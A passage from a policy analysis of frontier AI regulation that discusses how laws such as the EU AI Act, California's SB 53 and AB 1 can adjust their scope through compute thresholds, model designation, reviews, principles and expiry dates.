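Changing position when the facts change is sensible, but the speed of this change is a problem for the June strategy. If the right policy can move from testing releases to slowing research in three months, a law that takes a year to pass will often address a danger that is no longer the main one. Amodei partly acknowledged this in June, when he warned that early policy actions were at least a year behind AI's progress.

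The transparency stage also produced less evidence than its supporters hoped. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's abilities through its own testing, and little of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack came from SB 53.

### Building the ability to regulate

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend a great deal on being able to regulate well later. They call this radical optionality. It rests on four assumptions:

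- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- A technology with that much military importance will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Their proposals include confidential reports to the government, outside audits, more government testing, better protection against theft, and faster hiring at higher pay. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, since SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job involves managing catastrophic risk.

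Most of this would take companies little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Winter and Bullock take a radical position on spending. They would accept a 95% chance that a measure wastes money, because a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify almost any realistic cost. Sarma and colleagues see a danger in this kind of reasoning, since the threat of catastrophe can be used to justify nearly any precaution. They also point out that some harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the research that companies never attempted. Winter and Bullock respond by giving much more weight to the burden on innovation than to taxpayers' money,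 which at least makes the trade-off explicit.

Another objection is that a government with more power to regulate will be tempted to misuse it. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan for this reason. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they thought the government appeared to be misusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries.

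But without new powers, even a well-informed agency may be unable to stop a dangerous release. If better staff and information cut the delay in the break-even example from two years to one, preparation would save 100 instead of 175, and the break-even chance would rise from 11% to 20%. Radical optionality would still be worth a lot, but much of the benefit of early action comes from having the legal authority ready.

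### Rules that wait for a capability

A legislature could pass an if-then commitment now, meaning a rule that applies only once a specified capability appears. Companies would have few duties if the danger never came, and lawmakers could debate the rule before an emergency. Winter and Bullock favor this kind of rule as a way to stay flexible.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of making the response automatic. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their importance once a model reaches them, as METR and Anthropic did in November over automated research. Sarma and colleagues would instead treat milestones as reasons to reconsider policy. Their examples include AI that completes several-week software projects on its own,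 and the automation of more than half of AI research.

Reconsidering is a good response for an agency that can act on its conclusions, but much less useful for a legislature that then needs a year or two to pass a law. An automatic rule will sometimes take effect when it shouldn't, but if the first duties are modest, such as a pause for outside testing, a false alarm will probably do less harm than starting late.

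The right trigger also depends on the kind of harm. Sarma and colleagues would base security rules on what a model can do, even before its release, but would base help for workers on observed effects such as job losses. They say governments should still build unemployment and retraining programmes in advance, because these also take years to set up.

### Do weak early laws help?

The US frontier AI laws passed so far are fairly weak, and people who want much stronger ones disagree about whether passing weak laws helps. A weak law can expose dangerous behaviour by requiring companies to publish test results and by protecting whistleblowers, and this may build support for stricter rules. It also gives the government some practice at regulating AI. But politicians may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and campaigners may spend a year on a weak bill that they could have spent on a strong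 one.

Psychologists have studied a similar question, whether people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, and legislatures may behave differently from individuals.

California legislators show no sign of tiring of AI regulation, since AB 1 came only 15 months after Newsom signed SB 53. The Hugging Face attack probably did more than SB 53 to prompt AB 1, though legislators learned what to change from SB 53's failure to cover the attack.

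A weak federal law could do more harm if it stopped states from passing stronger ones. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it might leave a mistake uncorrected for years. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock accept that Congress will eventually need to override some state laws, but they think it should first decide what will replace them. A federal law that overrode them earlier could add the kind of extra delay that makes preparation not worthwhile in the break-even example.

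## How can a rule be written so that its scope can be changed later?

A legislature might leave a mistake in a law uncorrected for years, so drafters can write into the law how its scope may change. They can give a regulator the power to change the scope, tie it to something that changes without an amendment, or set a date for reconsidering it.

| Tool | Who decides | How fast it works | Information needed | How it can fail |
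|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change a threshold | A regulator, sometimes subject to a veto | Months | Trends in compute and capability | Nobody uses it, or the threshold moves the wrong way |
| Power to designate a model | A regulator | Weeks to months | Evidence about that model | The regulator doesn't know about the model |
| Scheduled review | A reviewer advises, the legislature decides | A year or more | Trends in compute and capability | Lawmakers ignore the advice |
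| Threshold relative to the frontier | Nobody, once it is law | At once | The largest or best current model | Older dangerous models drop out |
| Tests joined by "or" or "and" | Nobody, once they are law | At once | Whatever each test measures | "Or" catches harmless cases, "and" misses dangerous ones |
| Broad principle | The developer, then the regulator | At once, but disputes take months | The developer's actual practices | The developer reads it leniently |
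| Expiry date | The legislature | On the date | How well the rule has worked | A useful rule lapses |
| Standby rule | Whoever declares that the event has happened | Days to months | Evidence of the event | People dispute whether it has happened |

### Moving the EU threshold

EU legislators expected the 10^25 FLOP threshold to change. *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls it an initial threshold, and *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

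Of those two examples, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. The Act doesn't say which reason should take priority, so the Commission could justify changing the threshold in either direction. The two-bounds test for computer exports dealt with the same conflict.

*Chapter XI* of the Act sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. This is much faster than passing a new law, but AI can change a lot in the meantime. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2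 in six. The Commission would therefore have to set the threshold below the level it thinks is right on the day it decides.

The Commission hasn't changed the threshold so far. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. In October 2025, the Commission's research arm published six reports on how the Act regulates general-purpose models, including studies of compute thresholds and benchmarks, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission still hadn't committed to one by April 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The official text of 27 July 2026 still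 sets the threshold at 10^25, and it seems not to have changed by early December.

A more likely reason than lack of research is that the people asking for an update didn't all want the same one, and leaving the number alone is at least predictable.

### Designating a single model

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel may raise an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk (European Commission's *Article 90*). The Act lists criteria for the decision, and European Commission guidance says that autonomy or the use of software tools can be decisive for models that run AI agents.

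Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

The Commission has to find out about such a model first. For an open-weight model, that may come too late, because people may understand a model's full capabilities only once it is on the market, as the Act's preamble acknowledges.

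The Commission got better tools for this on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It can also have a model withdrawn, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report. The report quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

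There is no public sign that the Commission has yet designated any model below the threshold.

### Reviews that only advise

California's SB 53 leaves changes in scope to the legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer".

Even if lawmakers accepted the first recommendation at once, an ordinary bill would change nothing until January 2028.

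AB 1 came before the first review was due. A scheduled review is more useful in a year when no incident forces lawmakers to look at a definition that has stopped working.

Some pending bills would give agencies more than an advisory role. SB 27 would let a state agency adjust its limits on the pace of AI progress, and the federal FRONTIER Act would let a regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them.

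### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The threshold would rise without an amendment as the largest runs grew, and the number of covered companies would probably stay small.

But a relative threshold loses track of a fixed danger faster than a fixed threshold does. The threshold rises while better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. If the largest run grows by a factor of s each year, the crossing time becomes:

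t = ln(C0 / T) / ln(g × s)

If an ability takes five times the threshold's compute today and efficiency triples each year, a fixed threshold covers that ability for about 18 months. If the largest run also grows fivefold a year, a threshold that rises in proportion to it covers the ability for about seven months.

A relative threshold also depends on information that companies keep secret. A developer can't tell whether it is covered without knowing how much compute its largest rival used, and a bigger run could change the threshold next month. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and publish the resulting threshold every quarter, which would give developers a definite number to plan around.

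### "Or" and "and"

Suppose one test misses 30% of dangerous models and another misses 40%, and their mistakes are unrelated. A rule that covers a model if it meets either test misses only 12% (0.3 × 0.4), while a rule that requires both misses 58%. But the first rule also covers more harmless models. If the tests wrongly catch 10% and 20% of them, and these mistakes are also unrelated, the first rule catches 28% and the second 2%. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a model that takes little compute to train is usually cheap too. Adding a second test therefore helps less than these figures suggest.

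The choice also affects how long a rule lasts. An "and" rule stops working when any one of its tests goes out of date, while an "or" rule can still apply through the tests that work. SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have gone out of date within months, after DeepSeek's cheap training run. Winter and Bullock note that earlier versions of the bill had no cost test and a definition that was easier to update. They think lawmakers probably added the cost test to reassure startups. It did reassure them, but it also meant that only another bill could have fixed the definition.

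### Three models under three tests

Three invented models show how a fixed threshold, a relative threshold and designation can give different results.

- A flagship model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and is an expert hacker.
- A compact model, distilled from the flagship with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, hacks almost as well.
- A video generator took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and can't hack at all.

All three are on the market from the start, and they remain equally dangerous or harmless for two years.

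The fixed test covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The relative test covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The largest run's compute starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, so the relative threshold starts at 5 × 10^25 and rises to 2.5 × 10^26 after one year and 1.25 × 10^27 after two. Under the designation test, the regulator can investigate one model a year and begins with the flagship because it is famous.

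| Test | Covered at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Flagship, video generator | Flagship, video generator | Flagship, video generator |
| Relative | Flagship | Flagship | None |
| Designation | None | Flagship | Flagship, compact model |

The fixed test makes the same two mistakes throughout. The relative test correctly leaves out the video generator, but eventually stops covering the flagship, which can still do as much damage as before. Lawmakers could keep any model covered once it has met the test, though a new model with the same abilities would still not be covered.

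Designation eventually leads to the right classification, but by then the compact model has been available for two years. If its developer published the parameters, anyone who wanted a copy already has one.

A rule that covered any model that met the fixed test or was designated by the regulator would cover all three models after two years. If the video generator's provider could then show that the model posed no systemic risk, the rule would cover only the two dangerous models. As written, the EU Act already works this way. Its weakness is that the regulator has to find the compact model and act quickly.

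### Principles in place of detailed rules

Lawmakers can also keep a duty current by stating it broadly. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that requires a particular test for dangerous capabilities. A rule is easier for developers to follow and for regulators to enforce, but it may go out of date or encourage box-ticking. A principle adapts better, but leaves people less sure what they must do.

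SB 53's list of reportable incidents probably left out the Hugging Face attack, whereas a principle, such as a duty to report any serious failure to control a model, would almost certainly have covered it. However, a principle only settles what a covered developer must do, so the law still needs a test for which developers are covered.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The approach should probably become more rule-based over time. They give seven assumptions behind this advice:

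- Frontier risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

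The assumptions about poorly understood risks and new safety practices still look right. But the plan relies on close oversight while assuming that regulators have little expertise, so building that expertise is essential. If a company can interpret "safe" for itself and its regulator can't challenge the interpretation, the company is close to regulating itself. The last assumption fits Anthropic or OpenAI much better than a startup. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules may be better if their assumptions don't hold.

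### Expiry dates and standby rules

An expiry date makes lawmakers reconsider a rule, but the date matters less than what happens if they do nothing. The Commission's power to change the EU threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. Either can also revoke the power at any time. ARI's proposed federal scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Congress passes so few bills that a rule could lapse even if most members supported it. With automatic renewal, a useless rule can survive because nobody acts to oppose it.

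Expiry dates seem better suited to individual decisions than to whole laws. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would expire unless the government made a new finding to renew them. An EU designation has no expiry date, so the provider has to argue to have it removed.

A standby rule is already law but takes effect only when a stated event happens. In 2025, the EU considered one for its duties on high-risk uses such as hiring. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a proposal to delay the duties to as late as December 2027, depending on when the technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready. Legislators settled on fixed dates instead.

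The proposed trigger made sense because companies can't easily follow a rule before the standards for it exist. But companies wouldn't have known when the duties would start, and any company that helped write the standards could have gained by working slowly. A final deadline limits that problem. If the trigger is a dangerous capability, the company may control the evidence, so a drafter would also want an outside evaluator with the power to declare that the capability has appeared.

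### A definition too flexible to enforce

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks, and define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. This definition would never go out of date. But in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernandez argues that it couldn't work, because the law has to act before the harm occurs, and if extinction were the proof of a violation, nobody would be left to enforce the ban.

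A court could act on a forecast that a system might cause extinction, but experts disagree about such forecasts, and a company could keep training the system during the litigation. Pathogen researchers in the United States already face a similar problem, because their rules also depend on a forecast of harm.

Hernandez prefers measurable thresholds like those in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. For AI, the equivalent might be a system's demonstrated ability to copy itself without help, gather resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people. These are only illustrations, and all three are harder to measure than plutonium. Hernandez expects that if nobody defines such thresholds, policymakers will fall back on compute limits and company lawyers will find ways around them.

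*What could a policy banning AGI look like* raises one possible reply, that courts handle vague terms all the time. Hernandez answers that society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Another reply, in a discussion of Hernandez's post *Most "AGI ban" proposals define AGI by outcome*, is that a campaign slogan doesn't need the detail of a statute. The US ban on assault weapons had a simple name, but the law also covered ammunition magazines and defined the banned ones as those holding more than ten rounds. This is a fair defense of the slogan, but someone still has to work out a similarly precise threshold for AGI.

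A definition can be easy to change without being vague. If a law covers models above "the threshold that the agency publishes each January", every developer can look up the number, and the agency can publish a different one next year.

### Is so much discretion safe?

Developers need to know before an expensive training run whether a rule will apply. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the EU Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, because "systemic risk" is less a concrete threshold than a placeholder for what nobody knows about these models. Drafters can reduce uncertainty for developers by announcing changes in advance and allowing more time to comply for runs already under way. The EU's objection period normally provides at least three months' notice. Longer notice helps developers but leaves dangerous models outside the rule for longer.

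Governments can also misuse discretion. A regulator might designate a company's models to punish it for annoying the government, or raise a threshold to help a favoured local company. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously, but think it should be handled by limiting the delegated power and having elected bodies oversee it. They argue that a government with no capacity to regulate is more likely to act clumsily in an emergency.

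The EU's safeguards, which include written criteria, reassessment and a veto for Parliament and the Council, mostly protect companies from too much regulation. When the Commission does too little, the scientific panel can raise an alert, but the Commission still decides whether to designate the model.

A flexible scope could also grow steadily, as Hanson expects of agencies in general. A legislature can set outer limits, for example by letting a regulator choose any threshold between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP and requiring a new law for anything outside that range. These limits would eventually become outdated too, but more slowly than a single fixed threshold.

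Winter and Bullock point out that the US Supreme Court has recently restricted how much rulemaking power Congress can give agencies. A statute that names the danger, lists the factors to consider and limits the range of changes should therefore be easier to defend in court than one that lets an agency regulate any AI it considers risky. In the EU, the Commission can use delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. It can move the compute threshold, but only legislators could replace the AI Act's focus on models with rules for whole companies.

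### Who would do the work?

Most of these powers are of little use without people who understand the technology. The unit that would use the EU's enforcement powers had 36 staff when those powers began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. If Kumar and Manning's central forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 is right, a unit of 36 would have between four and five models per person, and a unit of 160 would have about one.

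Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was still facing criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

Part of the difficulty is that AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Winter and Bullock also blame slow hiring and, in the EU, pressure to balance staff by nationality. Among other measures, they suggest a reserve of outside experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

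A short-staffed regulator should probably rely more on automatic tests than on discretion. It could use a low compute threshold as a first filter and have its few experts look for dangerous models below that threshold.
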